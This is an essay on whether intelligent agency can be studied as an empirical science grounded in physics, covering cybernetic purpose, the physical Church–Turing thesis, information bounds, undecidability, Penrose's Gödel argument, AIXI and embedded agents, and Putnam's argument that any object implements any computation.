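# Whether intelligent agency can be studied as an empirical science grounded in physics

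## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a way that serves some goal. Bacteria, people, chess programs and thermostats all fit this loose description. Agency seems to come in degrees, and people mostly keep "intelligent" for agents that reach their goals in many different surroundings. Some researchers in physics, biology and computer science think agents can be studied by an ordinary empirical science, with quantities to measure and general statements that an observation could overturn. Some of them also expect that science to rest on physics, much as chemistry does. Others doubt that "agent" picks out a physical kind of thing.

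The difficulty appears even in a single cell. A bacterium in a dish where the sugar is stronger on one side will usually end up on that side. A biologist says it swam there to get food. A physicist can describe the same event as sugar molecules binding to receptors, proteins changing shape and filaments turning, but nothing in that description corresponds to "to get". The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2002) wrote in *What Is Your Question?*, a collection on the website Edge, that physics has only happenings and no doings, yet the bacterium is just a physical system. So he asked what a physical system has to be like before it can act "on its own behalf".

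In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) sets out at length a tentative definition of an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle links a process that runs by itself to one that must be driven. In a heat engine, the hot gas pushes the piston out unaided, and then something must push the piston back before the engine can fire again. Kauffman sketches a chemical counterpart in which a short strand of DNA makes more copies of itself than the reaction would normally yield. The breakdown of a phosphate compound supplies the energy for the extra copies, and light restores the compound. He does not present the definition as a discovery, because he considers definitions useful or useless rather than true or false.

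Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), states the puzzle as a dilemma. An agent is supposed to make things happen, but if physical law already fixes every event, an agent seems to have nothing left to bring about. So either the laws leave something undetermined or there are no agents. Yet a region of space with a human in it plainly differs from one without, although the same laws hold in both. Biehl keeps the laws and asks what sets some regions apart. Unlike Kauffman's definition, the thesis does not assume at the outset that agents need energy or work, because Biehl would count it as a finding if they did.

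### States, rules and computations

The state of a physical system is the set of quantities that, together with the laws of physics, determine what the system does next, or at least how likely each outcome is. For a dropped ball, height and speed are enough. The dynamics is the rule for how the state changes. Near the ground, ignoring air resistance, the ball's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second.

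A simulation is a computation whose states track the states of another system over time. For example, a person can simulate a ball falling from rest using a ledger with two columns, distance fallen and speed. Each line represents a hundredth of a second. On each line, the person adds the distance covered at the current speed, then increases the speed by 0.098 metres per second. After a hundred lines, the distance is 4.85 metres, compared with the exact answer of 4.9. Using steps of a thousandth of a second gives 4.895 metres, and shorter steps can bring the result as close to the exact answer as desired.

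A quantity with that last property is "computable", meaning that a step-by-step procedure can work it out to any required precision. *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives the standard account of such a procedure. A Turing machine reads a paper tape one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal conditions, and for each combination of condition and symbol, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which condition comes next. Turing's first example repeats four conditions in order. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first, only moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and only moves right in the fourth. It therefore prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Written after a binary point, these digits represent one third. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of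 any other such machine from its tape and prints the same sequence that machine would.

Researchers who study agents often replace real physics with a simpler system, such as a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change together by one local rule. In the best known, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Three live cells in a row therefore alternate between a row and a column unless something disturbs them. A certain pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. The rule only switches cells on and off, but anyone who watches the grid will say that the glider travels. This is a small version of Kauffman's puzzle, and an easier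 one, because the short rule above is all the physics the grid has.

### Goals, policies and information

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that something can have a goal without having a mind. It calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, because its hands don't work towards a final state, even though its maker had a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, because its own mechanism directs it to the target. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which the gap between where it is heading and where the target lies controls the correction to its course. The paper also grades feedback-guided behaviour by how far it predicts. An amoeba follows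 a source's current position, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

The paper makes Biehl's dilemma much less serious. "Teleology", the old word for explanation by ends, had become discredited because it seemed to put a cause later in time than its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues used it only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In that sense a torpedo has a goal even though it is as deterministic as a stone, so purpose doesn't require a gap in the laws of physics. The argument is weakest where it relies on the phrase "may interpret". Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. Much later work on agency tries to replace "may interpret" with a test, and researchers have proposed several competing ones.

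A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action for each history of observations. A thermostat's policy depends only on the present reading. If it is below 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the heating on. A bacterium's policy is roughly to keep swimming straight while the latest sugar reading is higher than the one before, and otherwise to tumble and swim off in a random direction. To compare the two readings, the bacterium has to retain some information from the recent past.

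How much a system's inner state has to do with its surroundings is a matter that one can put in numbers. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the two variables take the values x and y together, p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose that food is equally likely to lie to the left or the right of a cell, and that a molecule inside the cell has two equally common forms. If the form always matches the side, the molecule carries one bit of information about the food. If it matches three times in four, the molecule carries about 0.19 bits, and if it matches half the time, it carries none. Mutual information is useful to measure, but it does not single out agents, since tree rings share a good deal of information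 with past rainfall and have no goals.

None of these terms refers to experience. A researcher can study how a torpedo or a bacterium finds its target without settling whether either one feels anything. The formal tools for studying agency and consciousness also differ. As Biehl points out, the leading attempts to define consciousness mathematically apply to neural networks, which are inside an agent, and pick out one main structure there. They were not designed to find the agents in a universe.

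The 1943 paper came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Wiener began to think about purpose as feedback while working on it, and with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth he extended the idea from machines to animals and people. Cybernetics, the field that grew from this, flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s. Artificial intelligence diverged from cybernetics in the 1950s, when computer scientists began to model thought as the handling of symbols and gave less attention to the loop between a body and the world. Researchers have returned to the old question in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, though whether this field is a science is in dispute.

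### Theorem, framework and model

A claim is empirical if an observation could count against it. Much of the writing about agents is mathematics, which relates to observation in more than one way.

A theorem follows from its assumptions by proof, so no experiment can refute it. For example, Turing proved that no general procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will go on printing digits forever. A theorem may still not apply to something in the world that does not meet its assumptions.

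A framework is a mathematical language in which many models can be written, and no single observation refutes it. Newton's second law, F = ma, is the standard example. The physicist Frank Wilczek (2004), in *Whence the Force of F = ma?*, compared it to a common language, because the equation by itself does not specify which forces exist. Someone who sees a body accelerate can always say that a force of the size the equation requires was acting on it. *Basic Force Laws*, a section of an online physics text, explains that defining force this way turns the law into a definition, and that the law regains its content only if forces have properties besides obeying it.

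Hooke's law specifies the force a spring exerts as F = −kx, where x is the stretch and k the stiffness. If hanging half a kilogram on a spring stretches it by 9.8 centimetres, k is 50 newtons per metre. Newton's law, F = ma, then gives the time of one full bounce as 2π√(m/k), which is 0.63 seconds whatever the bounce's size. A stopwatch measurement could prove this prediction wrong. If the bounce took 0.9 seconds, a physicist would suspect Hooke's law, friction or the weight of the spring, and would keep F = ma.

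A model is a description of a particular target, definite enough to compare with that target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that one equation describes both a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, so the equation alone is not a model of either. *The math is not the territory*, a philosophical paper on one mathematical theory of living things, accordingly splits a scientific model into a structure and an interpretation. Models may also simplify a great deal, and the encyclopedia calls the extreme cases toy models. Researchers who look for agents in the Game of Life treat it as a toy model of physics.

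Whether frameworks can ever be refuted is less settled than the spring example suggests. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues hold that mathematical principles say nothing specific about the world until someone ties them to observable features of it. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) finds an empirical claim in the principle of least action, from which Newton's law follows, namely that dynamics derived from the principle describe real physical systems well. The two positions are compatible, because the claim that a framework suits a whole domain can be false even though the framework on its own cannot be. Physicists have in fact dropped force from their most basic equations, but they still use it for bridges and billiard balls because, as Wilczek says, it is much easier to work with. The neuroscientists brought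 together in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* drew the same distinction and ended up preferring the word "frameworks" for theories that nobody can test.

### Three claims about agents

The idea of a science of agents grounded in physics contains three claims, and people often treat an argument for one as if it supported all three.

The measurability claim is that agents are physical systems and that an observer can detect and measure their agency. The second part does not follow from the first. A banknote is a physical object, but examining its paper and ink alone will not show that it is money, because that depends on what people do with it. Agency could be like that. In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell crawling among red cells after a single bacterium. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) recalls the film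 at the start of a review of biological agency. Viewers see a chase, and if the measurability claim is right, something in the cell's motion justifies calling it one, and an instrument could detect it.

The law claim is that there are general statements, refutable by observation, about many kinds of agents. It could be false even if agency were easy to measure. Furniture, for example, is physical and measurable, but there are no laws of furniture. Similarly, bacteria, cats and thermostats may each pursue goals in their own way and have nothing in common except that they fit the definition of an agent. Biology is close to this position now. The same review finds that agency appears to be real and general among organisms, but that there is no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises.

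The derivation claim is that those general statements follow from the laws of physics. Here too, the statements can be true and general without following from those laws. For example, every known cell keeps its hereditary information in DNA. That statement covers an enormous range of organisms, and a single exception would refute it, but it may hold only because they all descend from a common ancestor. A law of agents might likewise hold only because of an accident of evolution.

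The derivation claim has content only if the statements about agents follow from the laws of physics across a wide range of starting conditions, and not only from the one that led to the organisms on Earth. If physics is deterministic, everything that happens, including the facts about DNA, follows from the laws together with the exact state of the early universe. The derivation claim would then be true of any regularity if it could assume that exact state. Kauffman raised a related worry when he observed that physicists supply the initial and boundary conditions of each problem by hand, whereas in the history of life the appearance of those conditions is what needs explaining.

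## The argument that physics is computable and agents are physical

A common argument for a science of agents starts from computation and has three steps.

1. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
2. Agents are finite physical systems.
3. So a universal computer can simulate every agent.

Step 1 is the physical Church–Turing thesis for finite systems, the claim that a universal computer can simulate every physical process in such a system. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. But it works just as well with "stone" in place of "agent". It shows at most that methods that work on the rest of nature also apply to agents, and it does not distinguish agents from stones. It also leaves open whether simulating a mind would explain it. The premises still matter, because if one were false, some agents might do things that no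 computable model could reproduce.

The argument requires physics to be computable, but it does not require the universe to be a computer. A computer can simulate a storm whether or not the storm is computing anything. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested that the universe is a computer, and Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak treat his suggestion as a separate thesis.

### From rule-following to physics

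Turing's machine was a model of a person who calculates by following rules with pencil and paper. Its limits apply to rule-following, and extending them to nature requires a further claim. Deutsch (1985) made that claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stating that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer working by finite means. Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. A machine works by finite means if each step moves only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

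Deutsch noticed that Turing's machine does not satisfy this principle in classical physics. A falling ball can be at any of a continuum of heights, and a Turing machine has too few finite inputs to represent each height separately. It can calculate the ball's motion to any required precision, but not exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. On whole numbers, it computes exactly the same functions as Turing's machine. Approximation is probably enough for the argument about agents, since nothing a bacterium does seems to depend on the thousandth decimal place of its position.

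In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) expected universal computers to be as computationally powerful as any physical system can be. He wrote that this would hold if space has finitely many dimensions and information in it has a finite density and travels at a finite rate.

Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, had already proved in 1980 that conditions like these are sufficient for machines that work in discrete steps without chance. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, summarise his four principles:

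- A set of states, and a rule that takes each state to the next, describe the device completely.
- States may have parts within parts, but only up to a fixed level of complexity.
- A limited number of types of basic part is enough to build every state.
- Each part of the next state depends only on a limited neighbourhood in the present state.

Gandy based the last principle, local causation, on the physical assumptions that the basic parts of a device cannot be arbitrarily small and that no influence travels faster than light.

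Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate the theorem for ordinary space. Their proof divides space into equal cubes. If the density of information is bounded, each cube has finitely many possible states, and if space is the same everywhere, all the cubes have the same possible states. If influences travel at a bounded speed, the state of a cube a moment later depends only on the present states of a fixed number of cubes around it. If the laws also do not change with time, one finite table describes the whole dynamics. If all but finitely many cubes start in a blank resting state, a Turing machine can store that starting state and apply the table repeatedly. A universe that met these conditions would be a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life but with a much bigger table.

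Arrighi and Dowek also show that the proof needs every one of these conditions. If a cube could hold any whole number, one tick of the clock could swap each number for another by a rule that no Turing machine can follow. If influences had no speed limit, what happens to a mark could depend, by a similarly uncomputable rule, on the length of an arbitrarily long row of marks beside it. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) gives the everyday example of a wire. The flow of information along it is bounded only if signals have a top speed and each stretch of wire holds a limited amount of information.

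According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), it is difficult to imagine a realisable device that breaks Gandy's principles, but Copeland and Shagrir readily imagine idealised ones. Gandy himself admitted with regret that Newtonian mechanics permits rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. Another example is a Turing machine that takes one second over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To find out whether a program ever halts, it could write 0 on its first square, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. Relativity excludes any version whose parts must move faster and faster without limit, but Copeland and Shagrir also cite relativistic candidates. They consider it an open empirical question whether real physics permits any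 such machine.

Quantum theory poses a more immediate problem, because a quantum bit, or qubit, has a continuum of possible states. A finite region therefore does not have finitely many states in the sense the classical proof needs. Arrighi and Dowek instead require that a measurement on a finite region have finitely many possible outcomes. They also exclude states with uncomputable coefficients, and with these changes they obtain a quantum version of the theorem. Without such restrictions, the postulates of quantum theory allow evolutions that violate the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicist Michael Nielsen described one that takes a number i and a bit, and flips the bit if the i-th Turing machine halts. Anyone able to carry it out could solve the halting problem. Nobody knows how to build it, but the example shows that the thesis does not follow from quantum theory alone.

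### How much information a brain can hold

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit that makes "finite density of information" more definite. He imagined lowering an object into a black hole. If the object had too much entropy for its size and energy, the total entropy of the universe would fall, against the second law of thermodynamics. In bits, the limit is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy including the energy of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Substituting E = mc² gives about 2.58 × 10^43 × m × R, with m in kilograms and R in metres. Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* applies this to a human brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres. The result is 2.58 × 10^43 × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The number of distinguishable states is then at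 most 2 to that power, which is roughly 10 to the power 7.8 × 10^41.

A brain is far below this upper limit. Brains are mostly water, and the thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water at room temperature is equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 bits, roughly 4 × 10^15 times less than the limit.

If a system has finitely many states and a fixed rule, one could in principle list every state with its successor, or with the probabilities of its successors if chance plays a part. Looking up states in this list would simulate the system without requiring any understanding of it. Finiteness is therefore a weak result, since such a list exists for a stone or a bucket of water as well as for a brain.

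The argument also doesn't show that the computation would be feasible. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, and could hold about the same number of bits if gravity also stores information. A conventional computer generally needs 2^n numbers to store the state of n qubits, so storing the state of about 400 qubits would use up that capacity. The same paper puts the memory of all the world's computers in 2001 at 10^21 bits, which it considers an overestimate. Practical simulations of agents leave out almost everything, and their success depends on keeping the right things. Knowing that an agent is finite doesn't help researchers choose what to keep.

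Some authors doubt that the bound establishes even finiteness. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, limits it to complete systems whose own gravity is weak, but a living brain constantly exchanges heat and blood with the rest of the body. *The Bekenstein Bound* reports counterexamples under one natural definition of the entropy and the energy, and a proof by Horacio Casini under another. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) objects that people move too readily from entropy to information, since the entropy in the bound may have no bearing on the infinitely many digits of a real number. *Universe creation on a computer* argues that a maximum entropy does not imply a finite number of states.

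A comment under Aaronson's blog post *Jacob Bekenstein (1947-2015)* removes part of the difficulty. According to the comment, the bound limits the number of qubits, and n qubits can reliably store and return at most n ordinary bits. So a brain may have a continuum of quantum states, but it can store and return only a finite amount of information. Arrighi and Dowek's quantum theorem relies on the same distinction.

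### Waves, chance and chaos

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an apparent counterexample in ordinary physics. It uses the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound, among other things. They specified a starting wave that a Turing machine can compute to any precision, and proved that the wave one unit of time later is not computable.

The effect depends on focusing. Suppose that the initial displacement f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point, that the medium starts at rest and that waves travel at speed 1. The displacement at the centre at time t is then f(t) + t f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. A function can be computable while its slope is not. One way to make such a function is to add infinitely many ripples, each finer than the last, whose heights shrink fast but whose slopes shrink at no computable rate. A machine can compute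 the height of the sum because the later ripples hardly change it, but this method fails for the slope, which focusing makes part of the displacement at the centre.

Real air has no ripples finer than the spacing of its molecules, so this wave exists only in an idealised continuous medium. Gandy gave a more general answer in a 1993 manuscript that Copeland and Shagrir quote. He considered a device meant to determine which of the first J programs halt. The longest running time among the programs that halt grows faster with J than any computable function. Gandy claimed that nobody could design a device that gets all J answers right without already knowing an upper limit on that time. But anyone who knew such a limit would not need the device, because they could run each program for that long and see which ones halt. He offered the claim as a challenge and did not think he could prove it in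 general. The physicist Tien Kieu replied that a quantum device could produce the limit as one of its outputs, with a small chance of error, though his proposal for such a device has drawn thorough criticism. Copeland and Shagrir consider the question open.

Chance raises a different problem for the thesis. If radioactive atoms decay at random, an endless record of their decays would almost certainly be a sequence that no Turing machine can print. The thesis is false if a simulation must reproduce that exact sequence. Deutsch's definition requires only that the computer and the system have the same probabilities for every outcome, and a Turing machine supplied with coin tosses can match those probabilities to any precision in the usual cases. This seems the right standard for agents, because two bacteria prepared in the same way would tumble at different moments and still count as good copies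 of each other.

Chaos limits prediction more than it limits computation. Consider a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step doubles any error in the starting number, so an error of one part in a billion makes the answer useless after about 30 steps. Forecasting another 30 steps requires another 30 binary digits of the starting number. A computer can still follow the rule exactly from any starting number that someone can specify. Chaos would count against the thesis only if physical states had infinitely many digits that no procedure could supply and that eventually affected the outcome. Whether they do is the same dispute as the one over the density of information.

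### Undecidable questions about matter

A type of question is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case of it correctly. One example is whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out, even though any laptop can run the game. Wolfram explained in 1985 how both can be true. A computer can always determine whether a pattern has died out after a given number of steps. On a finite grid, it can also always determine the pattern's eventual fate, because the grid must at some point repeat a state. The question becomes undecidable only when both space and time are unlimited.

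The best-known result of this type in quantum physics follows the same pattern. The spectral gap of a material is the energy difference between its lowest state and the next one up. Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)*, constructed artificial two-dimensional materials whose interactions encode the running of a Turing machine. Whether a given material has a gap depends on whether the machine halts, so no general procedure can determine which materials have one. However, the theorem concerns the gap of an infinitely large sheet. A computer can calculate the possible energies of a finite piece to any precision from a finite table of numbers. Agents are finite, so results about infinite sheets do not show that any agent is beyond simulation. *Undecidability in physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reviews the growing number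 of undecidability results.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms with an algorithm that derives consequences from them. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results imply that such a system cannot derive some truths. They infer that parts of reality are beyond any algorithm, and hence that the universe cannot be a simulation.

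The Game of Life is a good reply to this argument too. Any consistent set of axioms leaves some truths about its patterns unproved, yet a program can still simulate it, because computing the next state of the grid doesn't require proving anything about all future states. To rule out a simulated universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next state no machine can compute, and incompleteness alone does not provide one.

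Another idea in Wolfram's paper matters more for the study of agents. He called a system computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to follow it step by step, and he suspected that most physical systems are like this. A science of agents could then have perfect simulations but no laws, since a law is a kind of shortcut. Wolfram allowed that some questions about such systems may still have short answers. "Will the bacterium end up near the sugar?" seems to be one, because the answer is usually yes and we can give it without tracking the molecules. The computability of physics does not settle whether many questions about agents have short answers, so we have to find out empirically.

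### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The physicist Roger Penrose has given the best-known argument that some agents, namely human mathematicians, are beyond computation. It starts from Gödel's 1931 proof that if a machine could list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, those axioms cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. Gödel's example of an unproved truth is, in effect, a coded version of "these axioms do not prove this statement".

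In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argues that no program that mathematicians could know to be sound can establish exactly the truths of arithmetic that they can. A program is sound if it never proves a falsehood. Suppose there were such a program, and mathematicians knew it was sound. They could then see that its Gödel statement is true. The program cannot prove that statement, so the mathematicians could establish a truth that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

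Penrose accepts that agents are finite physical systems but rejects the claim that every physical process is computable. He thinks that gravity makes quantum states collapse through a process that is uncomputable and not yet understood, and that brains make use of this process. He therefore offers the human brain as a counterexample to the physical Church–Turing thesis.

Most logicians and philosophers who have answered him dispute the assumption that mathematicians could know the program is sound. Any such program can prove "if this program is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true". Mathematicians can conclude that the Gödel statement is true only if they also know that the program is consistent. A program that matched human reasoning might be too long and complicated for anyone to check. It might also be unsound, since mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders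 of modern logic, for example, built a system on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct their errors, so the argument should be about what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. But the argument is then about an ideal mathematician with unlimited time and memory. A real mathematician proves finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list of theorems, some program prints it. So nothing a mathematician ever does could show by itself that brains are uncomputable. The case for uncomputable physics in the brain would have to come from physics and neuroscience, and no experiment has yet found such physics.

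### What could count against the thesis

Like any finite list, the finite record of observations from an experiment is computable, because a machine could have it stored in its table. So no set of readings can directly contradict the physical Church–Turing thesis, which makes the thesis look unempirical.

Deutsch accepted this and still regarded the thesis as empirical. He compared it to the law that no finite process can bring a system to absolute zero. No thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it, so a measurement cannot refute that law directly. He called such principles "essential frameworks within which directly testable theories are formulated". A specific theory can refute a principle if it contradicts the principle and then passes its own tests.

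Deutsch also described how that might happen. Suppose a new physical theory predicts that a device will report, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. Experimenters could run the same programs on ordinary computers. If the device reported that a program never halts, and the program then halted, the new theory would be false. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a program that has not halted yet might still do so. If the device kept passing these tests, and the theory also made other successful predictions that nobody could separate from this one, physicists would have good reason to give up the thesis.

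No established theory has done this, and physicists have thoroughly tested theories that fit the thesis. That is respectable evidence, though it doesn't cover cases where gravity and quantum theory both matter. But the evidence comes from physics in general. No prediction about agents in particular follows from the conclusion that a computer can simulate every agent, so that conclusion does not directly support the law claim.

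### An ideal agent for computable worlds

Assuming that the world is computable allows an exact definition of an ideal agent. Under this assumption, some program generates everything the agent observes. The agent does not know which program, but it could consider them all.

Ray Solomonoff worked out the prediction half of this idea in the 1960s. In Solomonoff induction, every program that reproduces the observations so far gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A 100-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program that fits the same data. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Researchers have begun to test whether neural networks learn to predict in roughly this way.

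Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, up to a final step m. The weight of a possible history is

w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

where U is a universal Turing machine. In other words, the weight is large if short programs would turn those actions into those observations and rewards. With the history before step t held fixed, AIXI's next action is

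aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₘ] w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step, and each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that might follow. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. So AIXI considers every plan that can react to what happens, adds up the future rewards under every program that fits the past, and takes the first action of the best plan.

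Shane Legg turned this definition into a measure of intelligence, which Orseau and Ring set out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. A policy's score is its expected total reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, and AIXI has the highest score. The measurability claim seems to need a measure like this, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it depends on the choice of U, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

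AIXI is uncomputable. Finding the weight of a history requires knowing which programs produce it. Some programs run for a very long time before printing the next observation, and others run forever without printing it. No procedure can always tell the two apart, since it would solve the halting problem. As a computer ran more programs for longer, its total for the weight would rise, but it could not in general tell how much was still missing. Orseau and Ring conclude that an actual agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

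AIXI is also separate from the world it models. It sends only actions to the environment and receives only observations and rewards, and nothing in the environment can affect the machine that runs it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can completely describe a world that contains AIXI. The physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate every physical system, makes it reasonable to consider only computable environments. But if the thesis is true, AIXI cannot be a physical system.

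The "embedded agency" criticism is that real agents lack this separation. They are part of the world, smaller than it and built from its materials, and it can damage or alter them. AIXI can learn that touching a hot stove with its robot arm is followed by low rewards, but none of its hypotheses includes its own computation stopping. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that outside forces can change its memory or computer. Hutter's computable version, which limits the length and running time of the programs, also has no hypothesis in which its own computation stops.

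*AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of online posts, still treats AIXI as the right starting point for the mathematical study of agents. Its author wants to state the informal complaints about embedded agents rigorously within the theory, and expects that many of the problems can be fixed there or never arise in practice.

### Placing the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring model the agent as part of the world in stages. Their first agent has a fixed amount of memory, has a fixed amount of computing time per step, and can rewrite its own program. At the next stage, the agent's program and memory become part of the environment. The agent proposes a program for its next step, but the environment determines which program it actually gets.

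This already changes what an ideal agent can be. For any agent, there is now an environment that recognises the agent's program and always gives it a reward of zero, but gives every other agent a reward of one. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

Up to this point a separate machine with unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. At the last stage the environment does that too, and the distinction between actions and observations disappears. The value of a history becomes

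V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and the sum is over all possible values of πₜ. ρ is the probability that the world produces that content, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among those no longer than a set number of bits. The designers limit only the program's length, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Unlike AIXI, which is uncomputable, this agent can exist in the world because it is a finite string of bits that the world itself runs. But if ρ covers all computable worlds, no general procedure can find the best program.

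Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 for every step on which the heart survives and 0 otherwise. If gliders from outside can destroy the heart, the best starting square is the one that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time, which may require detecting the gliders and responding to them.

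In this world the agent's choices are simply what the grid computes. Orseau and Ring say that the only genuine choice is the programmers' choice of π₁, but that the programmers are part of the environment too. This is Biehl's dilemma again, in a world whose laws fit in a few lines. The definition also takes for granted which cells are the agent, whereas an observer of nature would have to find this out. The designers mark out the agent's cells at the start, but Orseau and Ring point out that its boundary may blur or disappear soon after the grid starts running. The formula can still assign a value to the agent's future without any rule for identifying the agent's cells.

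## Whether simulating a mind explains it

Orseau and Ring's ideal agent is a program that the world runs. In the Game of Life, the designers know which program that is because they put it there. Someone who studies a brain or a bacterium starts with the matter and has to work out which programs, if any, it runs. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separated this question from whether a computer could simulate a brain. He readily granted that it could, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock exchange. He was puzzled about what sort of fact about a brain would make it a computer.

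A pocket calculator shows 56 after someone enters 7 × 8 because it multiplies, and anyone who knows this can predict its answers without opening it. If brains compute in the same sense, identifying their computations would explain much of what people do. But a computer could simulate a stone as well as a brain, so the possibility of simulation doesn't show that brains compute, and a simulation might reproduce all of a person's movements without explaining any of them.

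### Programs in rocks and walls

A physical system implements a computation when it actually carries that computation out. On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a system does this if its physical states can be matched to computational states so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones.

A simple example shows the problem with this definition. Suppose a machine has two states and alternates between them in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, while a rock in the morning sun warms from some temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and T+1 and T+3 as "1", the rock also goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so by the definition it implements the machine.

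In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a general proof. He argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same state twice, because changing light and gravity from its surroundings always affect it. If the time from 12:00 to 12:07 is divided into seven one-minute stages, then no state occurs in more than one stage. The object implements a machine that runs through ABABABA if A means any of its states in stages 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B means any of its states in stages 2, 4 and 6. Other sequences only need a different grouping. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every finite machine that takes no input. For machines with inputs, he claimed only that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements the machine, whatever happens inside it.

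Many cognitive scientists believe that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. If rocks run every computation, these scientists must either give up that belief, as Putnam did, or accept that rocks have minds. The proof would also undermine the measurability claim, because if everything ran the same programs, nobody could identify agents by the programs they run.

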